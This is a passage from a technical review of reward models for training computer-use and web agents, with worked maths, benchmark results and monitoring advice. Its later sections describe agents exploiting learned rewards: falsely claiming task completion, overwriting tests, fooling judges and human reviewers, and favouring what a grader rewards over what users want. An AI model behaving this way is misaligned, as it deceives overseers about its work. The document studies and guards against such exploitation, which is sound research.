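### When every attempt gets the same score

If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the agent nothing. (A KL penalty can still change the policy, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out.) With a correct yes-or-no reward, an agent that succeeds with probability p produces such a group of G attempts with probability

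p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight independent attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 66 percent when the agent succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, 17 percent when it succeeds in 20 percent, and less than 1 percent when it succeeds in half. Some methods discard groups with identical outcomes to save computation.

False positives do the most damage on tasks that the agent can't yet do. If all eight attempts in a group fail, a correct reward scores them equally and the agent learns nothing from them. But a judge with a 10 percent false-positive rate accepts at least one of them 57 percent of the time, as in best-of-N selection. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.6 and the others get −0.4, so training favors one failed attempt over the other seven.

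Graded scores let the agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails. For example, an attempt that added the shoe to the cart in the wrong size can rank above one that never found the shop. But dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation makes trivial differences count as much as large ones.

Bonuses can also lead training to discourage successful attempts. Yoon and colleagues add up to 0.1 to the reward of a successful attempt if it took fewer steps than others at the same task. If four attempts succeed and one is faster than the other three, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. The three slower successes then each get an advantage of −0.6, so training makes their actions less likely.

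### How SeekJudge scores an attempt

SeekJudge divides the work of judging among four roles. In the shoe task, they would work as follows.

- **Ground** takes the screenshot before each action and identifies what the agent clicked, for example turning a pair of coordinates into "the size 9 button".
- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change, such as "size 9 is now selected".
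- **Seek** uses the resulting text timeline to reach a verdict. If the evidence is insufficient, it picks a screenshot and asks a question about it, such as which size the cart shows.
- **Analyze** answers that question from that one screenshot. Seek can repeat this for up to eight rounds.

The design shows each role at most two images at once because extra screenshots were found to make a judge's verdicts worse. Ground and Condense can also work while the agent is still acting, which cut the time that judging and other overhead added to each interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

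One 9-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge-9B, fills all four roles. To train it, Wan and colleagues collected 11,094 trajectories, including 6,500 from the human recordings in AgentNet. DeepSeek-V3.2 filled the Seek role and Gemini 3 Flash the other three, and SeekJudge-9B learned to reproduce their outputs. The labels came from model judges, even though many of the trajectories were demonstrations. People labeled only about 20 trajectories, and those labels helped refine the prompt that defines success.

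The table gives F1 scores for verdicts on whole trajectories.

| Judge | CUAStepBench | AgentRewardBench | OmniGUIRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2 | 76.6 | 85.1 |
| Same four roles, untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3 | 61.2 | 77.3 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 62.6 | 83.8 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 |

On AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own checkers score only 67.1 against the human labels. SeekJudge's final scoring step had used labels from all three test sets, but when Wan and colleagues scored each trajectory with a version built without that trajectory, the results changed by less than 2 points.

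SeekJudge outputs seven scores for the whole attempt, such as how much of the goal the agent completed, and puts each step into one of nine classes. A small regression model combines the seven scores into a trajectory score S. Each step class has a fixed value, from +0.15 for completing part of the task to −0.15 for a harmful action or a false claim of completion. For an attempt with N steps, the reward is

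reward = S + (2/N) × sum of the step values

If the successful shoe purchase has S = 0.9, with four neutral steps and one worth +0.15, its reward is 0.96. If the near miss has S = 0.3 and its click on size 9 is worth −0.15, its reward is 0.24. Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage instead of using one for the whole attempt, but this did not consistently improve results.

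### SeekJudge compared with checkers as a reward

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, separately on three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and operating-system tasks. Each part had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks. The table shows the average success rate on the test tasks, measured by OSWorld's checkers at five points during training.

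| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task checkers | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

SeekJudge outperformed the checkers by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.15, even though the checkers also graded the test. It scored higher in five of the six combinations of agent and domain. The lead was 5.1 points for UI-TARS but only 1.5 for Qwen. Assuming the same variation between runs, the standard error for one agent is about 1.6 points, so the UI-TARS result is much clearer, and the Qwen result is compatible with no difference. The other two model-based rewards did clearly worse than the checkers on Qwen.

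The standard error also covers only repeated runs on the same tasks. With so few test tasks, a different selection could change the result.

The checkers did produce better results on the training tasks. The Qwen agents succeeded in 56.2 percent of these when trained with the checkers and 48.9 percent when trained with SeekJudge. Each run included 200 to 400 attempts at every training task, so the checker-trained agents may have learned habits specific to those tasks. (The checkers also failed to confirm part of the improvement that SeekJudge recorded during training.)

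It's unclear how much the graded reward contributed. On Impress, the UI-TARS agent reached 35.9 percent with a yes-or-no version of SeekJudge, 33.6 percent with a continuous score, and 38.8 percent when the reward also included the step values. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so these results aren't enough to tell which version is best.

SeekJudge also depended on the checkers it replaced. According to an appendix, Wan and colleagues ran the untrained agent about 1,000 times on tasks from the three domains and labeled the attempts with OSWorld's checkers. They used these labels to fit the regression model behind the trajectory score, then froze it before training. The appendix doesn't specify whether the attempts included test tasks. The regression model's only inputs were five scores, with no information about the task, so it probably learned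 how to weight the scores rather than memorizing solutions. Still, a developer without checkers would need another source for the labels.

Wan and colleagues avoided this step in one experiment by training UI-TARS on Impress with the regression model from the offline tests, which hadn't seen any of the agent's attempts. Test success was 36.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent after training with the checkers. The regression model had also learned from labels, some from people and some from the checkers behind OmniGUIRewardBench. At least in this setting, the labels didn't have to be for attempts by the agent being trained.

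### Inspecting the machine after the attempt

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the judge access to the machine after the agent has finished, as VeriCUA does. Their system, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that takes the fewest resources to collect.

1. It tries to reach a verdict from the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
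2. If this isn't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots.
3. If the outcome is still uncertain, it runs commands or operates the applications itself. For the shoe task, it could open the cart and check the size.

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, rose from 22.4 to 34.3 percent. All the other model-based rewards in the comparison also improved the agent. The best was ProRe, another system that probes the environment, with which the agent reached 30.5 percent. The 3.8-point difference is about 14 of 361 tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

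Differences in accuracy may explain the ranking. On attempts by the same agent before this training, VAGEN had a precision of 88.5 percent and a recall of 90.1 percent against human labels, compared with 80.2 and 81.7 percent for ProRe. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's access to the machine, its F1 against the checkers fell from 72.2 to 63.4 percent.

VAGEN is a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no training on demonstrations or checker labels. Its results support using an accurate judge as a reward, but no run used checkers as the reward, so the results don't show how close VAGEN came to a checker. VAGEN is also expensive to run. It took about 15 steps to judge each of this agent's OSWorld attempts, and at that rate, judging the 96,000 training attempts would take a large commercial model nearly 1.5 million steps.

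### What each reward learned from

Other developers have trained agents on the verdicts of prompted judges. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a web agent earns a reward only if GPT-4.1 judges its attempt successful and the agent used the correct format. To reduce the cost, its developers also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge attempts at tasks generated from user manuals. Their system, MAGE, also gives the agent a written plan for each task.

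| System | Source of the reward's judgments | Role of checkers |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | Trained on outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | Labeled about 1,000 attempts for the final score |
| VAGEN | Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None in the reward |
| OpenWebRL | Prompted GPT-4.1, or a small model trained on 12,500 of its verdicts | None in the reward |
| MAGE | Prompted GPT-5.4 | None in the reward |
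| SWE-RM | Trained on about 100,000 software attempts | Tests supplied the labels |
| InversePRM | Trained to separate expert demonstrations from the agent's attempts | Helped choose which policy to keep |

Only InversePRM learned its reward from demonstrations, and its policy gains were in a text game. None of these systems combined successful recordings with constructed failures, as ARMAP and ExeVRM did. The results for desktop agents therefore show that a model-based reward can improve an agent, but they do not show that a reward learned from demonstrations would be good enough to do so.

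An improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward caused it. On spreadsheet tasks, MAGE, which combines plans with reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts, raised UI-TARS from 14.5 to 34.0 percent. The plans alone raised it to 25.5 percent, and reinforcement learning alone to 14.9 percent. Training on the verdicts seems to have helped mainly in combination with the plans, although each partial version had only one run.

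### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can remove the average error. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, apply it to a prompted Qwen2-VL-7B that sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. Let v be the verdict (1 for success and 0 for failure), f the false-positive rate and m the share of successes that the judge rejects. The corrected reward is

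corrected reward = (v − f) ÷ D, with D = 1 − f − m

The judge from earlier sections accepts a fraction f = 0.1 of failed attempts and rejects a fraction m = 0.2 of successful ones, so D = 0.7. An accepted attempt receives a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Successful attempts therefore average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and failed ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect judge would give.

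The developers set aside a third of their 7,560 synthetic tasks, with success labels, to estimate the error rates. They then trained UI-TARS with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt with a learned prediction instead of a group average. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
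| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even this weak judge produced a useful reward, but the benefit of the correction is harder to explain. With constant error rates, the formula only multiplies every reward by one number and adds another, so it can't change which attempts rank highest. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change makes no difference to this kind of training in expectation, though it can affect stability. If error rates differ between operating systems, the correction should matter more for the shared agent, because it changes how much each system counts. But it added an average of 1.6 points for the shared agent and 5.1 for the separate ones. The larger gain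 may come from the changed reward scale or from chance.

The correction has no effect in GRPO because normalizing the rewards within each group cancels it. Suppose the judge accepts two attempts in a group of four. As in the first section, the raw rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14. Their average is 0.57 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The correction cancels for any constant error rates with D above zero. It also cancels if the rates are estimated separately for each task, because every group contains attempts at a single task. The correction would change the advantages only if the rates differed between attempts at the same task, for example because the judge is more lenient on long ones.

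El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this cancellation occurs, and propose dividing by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They test both versions on grade-school mathematics with a small language model.

| Source of the errors | No correction | Reward formula only | Formula and adjusted division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
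| Reward model based on Llama | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

According to El Mansouri and colleagues' own proof, the first two columns describe the same training method. The 3.7-point difference between them is therefore probably random variation between runs, although the researchers take the drop to 72.8 percent as evidence that the formula alone does harm. The gains of 2 to 3 points in the last column are no larger than this difference.

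Errors still weaken the training signal, and this formula can't restore it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO moves toward correct answers as long as D is above zero. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how much the average update shrinks. With D = 0.7, it falls to about 66 percent of its normal size on a task where the agent succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and to 23 percent where it succeeds in 1 percent.

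These results give a rough idea of whether a reward trained on demonstrations could work. ExeVRM has a D of about 0.70, estimated from its recall and false-positive rate on its test recordings. ProRe has a D of about 0.73, estimated from its results on UI-TARS attempts, and training with it still improved the agent by 8 points. This suggests that a reward like ExeVRM may already be accurate enough to train an agent on familiar software.

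This estimate assumes that the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the agent can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse. A value of D measured before training can't show which kind of error the reward model makes.

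## How agents exploit the learned reward and what limits it

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behavior the reward model accepts, including failures it accepts by mistake. The agent can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but if the reward model reliably accepts one kind of failure, training can teach the agent to produce it. The result is over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true success stalls or falls.

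### How a rare error becomes common

The judge from earlier sections accepts 80 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. If an agent succeeds in 40 percent of its honest attempts at the shoe task, the judge accepts 38 percent of all those attempts. Suppose the agent very occasionally does nothing except report that the shoe is in the cart, and the judge accepts 95 percent of these empty claims.

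| Share of attempts that are empty claims | Mean reward | True success | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 40% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.39 | 40% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 36% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 20% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 4% | 4% |

The first row corresponds to one empty claim in 1,000 test attempts, which a developer could easily miss. But the average reward is 0.95 for an empty claim and only 0.38 for an honest attempt, so training tends to raise the share of empty claims. Even an agent that always succeeded at the task would have this incentive, because the judge would accept only 80 percent of its attempts. The incentive is strongest on hard tasks. If honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the time, the judge accepts 13.5 percent of them, and the average reward for an empty claim is seven times as high.

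The value D from the previous section, one minus the sum of the two error rates, starts at 0.70. When half the attempts are empty claims, the judge accepts 63 percent of all failures and D drops to 0.17, although the judge hasn't changed. When 90 percent of the attempts are empty claims, the judge accepts a larger share of failures than of successes.

### A reward that rose while success fell

Choudhury found over-optimization in an ALFWorld agent trained to maximize reward from AgentPRM, a step reward model trained on 10,000 attempts. The agent's success rate began falling after 400 training steps, dropping from 82 to 70 percent, while the learned reward on validation data kept rising. A developer who tracked only that reward would have kept training as the agent got worse.

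This reward model learned from the game's own success signal. One learned from demonstrations could be easier to exploit, because its constructed failures include only the mistakes the developer thought of.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data. Diverging scores on the agent's new behavior would have warned the developer, but all the scores rose together. This is probably because the training data all came from the same pool of attempts, which had no examples of what the agent later learned to do. Using different models may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

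### Exploited judges in desktop and web training

In the SeekJudge experiments, the reward and OSWorld's checkers each graded every training attempt as a pass or fail. Wan and colleagues report how the two pass rates changed over 75 rounds for the Qwen agent, averaged over three groups of tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

| Reward | Rise according to the reward | Rise according to the checkers | Unconfirmed rise | Reward's pass rate minus checkers', start | Same gap, end |
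|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge started stricter than the checkers and ended up far more lenient, and the checkers confirmed only a sixth of the improvement it recorded. This is strong evidence of exploitation. The rise in score that the checkers did not confirm was smallest for OS-Themis, but the agent trained with it also improved little, so a reward that is hard to exploit isn't necessarily useful. With either reward, average success on the test tasks across both agents was lower after 75 rounds than after 15.

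SeekJudge's unconfirmed rise may not be exploitation, since checkers miss some real successes. If checkers recognized 70 percent of these successes, a true improvement of 13.6 points would appear as 9.5. The same correction would account for only 7.3 of CUAJudge's 30.1 points. These runs were short, and longer training could still expose weaknesses in SeekJudge.

*OpenWebRL* reports a similar failure on live websites. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model acted as judge, the training reward was higher than with GPT-4.1, but success on test tasks was substantially lower. A judge of the same size trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts didn't have this problem. Agents trained with it averaged 68.3 percent across three benchmarks, compared with 68.4 percent for agents trained with GPT-4.1. On 500 attempts from different stages of training, the small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8 percent of the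 time, although agreement doesn't reveal errors the two share.

The number of training passes over each batch of attempts also matters. The *OpenWebRL* agent kept improving with two passes. With three, the training reward stayed high, but test success peaked early and then declined.

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained UI-TARS on desktop tasks with verdicts from a prompted Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to report failure. Success on the feasible tasks rose from 11.3 to 15.8 percent, but the published averages imply that success on the impossible ones fell from about 90 percent to about 70. The average success rate across all tasks partly hides this decline. They suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognize an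 impossible request.

The training data included impossible tasks. In a smaller experiment with three applications, leaving these tasks out lowered success on impossible test tasks from 41.3 to 22.1 percent.

An agent can also raise its score just by changing its wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that searched for defects. After the agent changed its phrasing, its judge gave it higher scores, but its precision at finding defects did not change.

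### Which false positives a policy finds

The best controlled evidence on this question comes from reasoning tasks, in which a model writes an answer without operating any software. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker was deliberately designed to also accept wrong answers that contained a particular trigger.

| Trigger | Result of training |
|---|---|
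| None | 85.6% of answers correct |
| The word "python" | 0.6% correct |
| Opening with "Certainly" | 64.3% correct, with no further progress |
| A trigger that worked only half the time | The model didn't exploit it |

The loss depended on the product of how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training. This suggests that claiming success without doing the work is more dangerous to a shopping agent's training than an elaborate forgery, because the agent already ends most attempts by announcing success.

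Similar failures occur without a planted flaw. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. One policy learned to exploit a verifier that wrote out its verdict but not one that classified answers directly. This single comparison suggests that a scoring layer like ARMAP's may be harder to exploit than a written verdict.

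Imitation can trigger reward hacking. In another experiment, six models first learned from solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained a hack such as overwriting the tests. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the imitation stage also learned to hack, but their true success levelled off rather than collapsing. A web agent that starts by imitating recordings could learn to claim completion falsely in the same way, so removing recordings with false claims would protect the policy as well as the reward model.

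*ZeroGUI* and *OpenWebRL* are training studies of agentic verification, although Gupta and Joshi write that no such studies exist yet. Neither planted a known error, so they can't show which errors an agent will find.

A model might also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that adopts a coding style after learning that its grader rewards that style may be trying to score well, or it may have inferred that the user wants the style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another.

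They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and later versions sided with the grader more often. A policy like this could use what it has learned about graders to search for an empty claim instead of finding one by chance. The experiment shows that the tendency can develop, but not how common it is among web agents trained on a learned reward, because it didn't include any.

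### Keeping the policy close to an earlier version

The KL penalty from the previous section discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy. If training maximizes the mean reward minus β times the KL distance, the best policy is

new probability of a behavior ∝ reference probability × exp(mean reward ÷ β)

In the shoe example, empty claims earn 0.57 more than honest attempts. With β = 0.2, the penalty lets their odds grow by a factor of exp(0.57/0.2), or about 17, so their share rises from 0.1 percent to 1.7 percent. With β = 0.1, it reaches 23 percent. (These values apply to whole attempts, so they aren't recommended settings for real training.)

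The penalty also limits useful changes. If a better search strategy raised the acceptance rate from 38 to 80 percent, the odds of the agent using it could grow by a factor of only about 8 with β = 0.2. The penalty would therefore hold back the better strategy more than the empty claim.

AgentPRM uses the previous round's policy as the reference because the reward model learned from that policy's attempts. This allows steady progress, but the limit moves with the policy. With a fixed reward model and β = 0.2, the share of empty claims would grow from 0.1 percent to 1.7, 23 and then 84 percent over three rounds, so the method needs a new reward model in every round.

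A penalty can slow exploitation but doesn't correct the reward, and the experimental evidence that it helps is mixed. In *ZeroGUI*, success was higher with a moderate penalty than with a much weaker one, a much stronger one or none. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting to the training tasks, which isn't the same as less exploitation. The SeekJudge and *OpenWebRL* agents improved without any penalty, while the AgentPRM agent lost 12 points even though its method includes one.

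### Retraining the reward on new attempts

Retraining the reward model addresses the cause more directly. AgentPRM did this in each of three rounds, using the latest policy's attempts, and its success rate rose every round to reach 88.1 percent. Choudhury attributes the plateau within each round to over-optimization and found that updating the reward model allowed further progress, though the third round added little. Hu and colleagues describe the same approach in WebRL, a system for training web agents, but consider keeping a judge reliable under sustained training an open problem.

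The main difficulty in retraining is getting labels, which AgentPRM took from the game. When a task has no checker, the labels have to come from people or another judge, and a judge may accept the same failures that retraining is meant to remove.

InversePRM avoids this by treating all the agent's new attempts as negative examples, including the successful ones. Learning from demonstrations helps here because an expert never makes an empty claim, so retraining should lower the score of such claims as they become common.

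A developer can also retrain the reward model on specific exploits. In a reasoning study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers fine-tuned a judge on phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the new judge prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found other phrases that the improved judges accepted between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

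### Changing the score and the evidence behind it

Using the lowest step score as the reward for an attempt stops an agent from earning more by adding harmless steps, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. There is little evidence on how much this helps in training, and the Double-Helix abstract reports no comparison with other rules for combining step scores.

Scoring an attempt by its lowest-scoring step also favors short attempts. If the reward model mistakenly gives a low score to 5 percent of correct steps, a correct ten-step attempt has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one such step, compared with 10 percent for a two-step attempt. An empty claim has only one step, so a reward model that scores claims too generously would make it the safest choice.

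Better evidence supports withholding the agent's narration from the judge. Yang and colleagues tested different judge inputs on the same set of hand-labeled attempts, then trained a separate agent with each version of the reward.

| Input to the judge | Precision | Recall | Agent's success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
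| All screenshots, with repeated votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

These figures imply that adding the agent's responses made the judge accept about three-quarters more failures. Voting reduced accepted failures by about 40 percent compared with a single verdict on the screenshots. The main version requires four favorable verdicts for a reward, which quadruples the judge calls and rejects more real successes. The best reward for training had the lower recall, which supports the view that false positives do more damage than false negatives, but the differences in success are small and each row reflects one trained agent.

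This rules out tasks that end in a written answer and lets the agent control which pages appear. When Wan and colleagues added extra screenshots to a judge's input, the judge became more lenient. Its precision fell from 56 to 45 percent, while its recall rose slightly. An agent might therefore get a higher reward from such a judge by visiting extra pages.

SmartSnap, another system that Hu and colleagues describe, trains the agent to select screenshots that prove its success. This leaves the judge with less to process but gives the agent more control over the evidence. For example, the agent could submit a screenshot of the product page with size 10 selected and omit the later change to size 9.

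Inspecting the final state makes false claims much harder to pass off. If an agent says it added an item to a cart, the check can find that the cart is still empty. VAGEN inspects the state by operating the machine after the attempt, while *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses code. AI agents built its 32,112 tasks, each with a program that inspects the result. One agent constructed the correct final state, and another wrote the check without access to the first agent's scripts, so that the check would test the outcome and not the procedure. In three runs with about 1,400 to 12,000 tasks, training improved the agent without the gap between reward and success that exploitation produces.

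This requires software that the developer can control, reset and inspect, which rules out most live shops. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a check of the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. For example, an agent could place and cancel an order before putting the right shoe in the cart, and still pass. Agents can also exploit checks that are too loose.

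### Auditing the attempts with the highest scores

People can look for a reward model's false positives among the trajectories it scores highest. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this during training. It uses a model of the environment to construct hypothetical trajectories, including ones with the highest predicted reward, and asks a user to label them. If the user labels a high-scoring trajectory as bad, retraining corrects the mistake before an agent can exploit it. The method also looks for trajectories on which several reward models disagree, ones with very low predicted reward, and ones unlike the existing data.

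In a navigation task, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75 percent of the time. However, the users were simulated, the tasks were simple, and the result reflects the whole method, not just the high-reward examples. Realistic web sessions would also be much harder to construct. Web-agent developers can instead audit the highest-scoring attempts their agents have made.

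The audit should include a random sample of accepted attempts, because the exploit may not receive the highest scores. If 1 percent of attempts in the shoe example are empty claims, they make up about 2.5 percent of accepted attempts, and a random sample of 100 accepted attempts has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. If empty claims make up 10 percent of attempts, a random sample of ten accepted attempts gives about the same chance.

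Finding an exploit doesn't remove it from the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, using a fully reliable checker at every tenth training step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Getting human verdicts that often would be impractical for most agents, so audits are better used to repair the reward and decide when to stop training.

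Audits also miss failures that fool people. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained against a stronger judge learned to write answers that fooled both that judge and the more trusted one used for evaluation. An agent could mislead human reviewers in a similar way, especially if they rely on its final message.

### Monitoring without a checker

A developer can combine automatic warning signs with a small number of human verdicts.

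1. **Set aside two groups of tasks before training.** One contains ordinary tasks. The other contains tasks that people have confirmed to be impossible, such as buying a shoe the shop doesn't sell. If the reward model accepts a claim to have completed an impossible task, that is a false positive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes how an accidental test of this kind exposed an agent that was reading the answer key, because it passed a case that no honest agent could pass.
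2. **Run each saved version of the policy on both groups.** Record the mean reward, the share of attempts accepted, the number of steps and the share that end in a claim of success. An unusual change is a reason to look at the attempts, but not proof of exploitation. In *OpenWebRL*, the average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9 while the agent was getting better.
3. **Score the same attempts again with altered inputs.** First, pair each attempt with an unrelated instruction, which the reward model should almost always reject. If it accepts more of these pairs as training goes on, the agent has probably found something that earns reward regardless of the task. Then, if the reward model takes the agent's text as input, rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In one reasoning study, 43 percent of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers.
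4. **Have people judge a random sample of ordinary attempts.** Draw separately from the accepted and the rejected ones, and hide the scores and the agent's final claim unless the task requires a written answer. Review the ten highest-scoring attempts as well, but leave them out of the estimate below because they aren't a random sample.
5. **Estimate the true success rate.** If the reward model accepts a share a of attempts, p is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and q is the share of rejected attempts that succeeded, then

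success rate = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Here is the estimate for the shoe agent before exploitation and after half its attempts have become empty claims.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts accepted (a) | 38% | 67% |
| Successes among accepted attempts (p) | 84% | 24% |
| Successes among rejected attempts (q) | 13% | 12% |
| Estimated success rate | 40% | 20% |

With human verdicts on 60 accepted and 40 rejected attempts, each estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 40 to 20 percent. A 12-point fall like the one in AgentPRM would be only a little over two standard errors of the difference between two estimates, so the developer should confirm it with a second sample.

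A human audit of 100 verdicts would take about 78 hours at the 47 minutes per trajectory that *OSReward* required, or less than two hours with a quick review of one minute each. A practical schedule is to run the automatic tests on every saved policy and the human audit on a few, including the final policy and any that trigger a warning. An auditing agent could do a first pass. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which a model had exploited the judge.

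If the reward has risen but the estimated success rate has clearly fallen, the developer should stop training and return to the last policy that passed an audit. The developer can then add the attempts that exploited the reward to the reward model's negative examples, and add real successes that look similar to its positive examples, so that the model doesn't just learn to reject short attempts or confident messages.

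A repaired reward model needs an audit on tasks that were not used to repair it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 directories of code agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on those directories, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.
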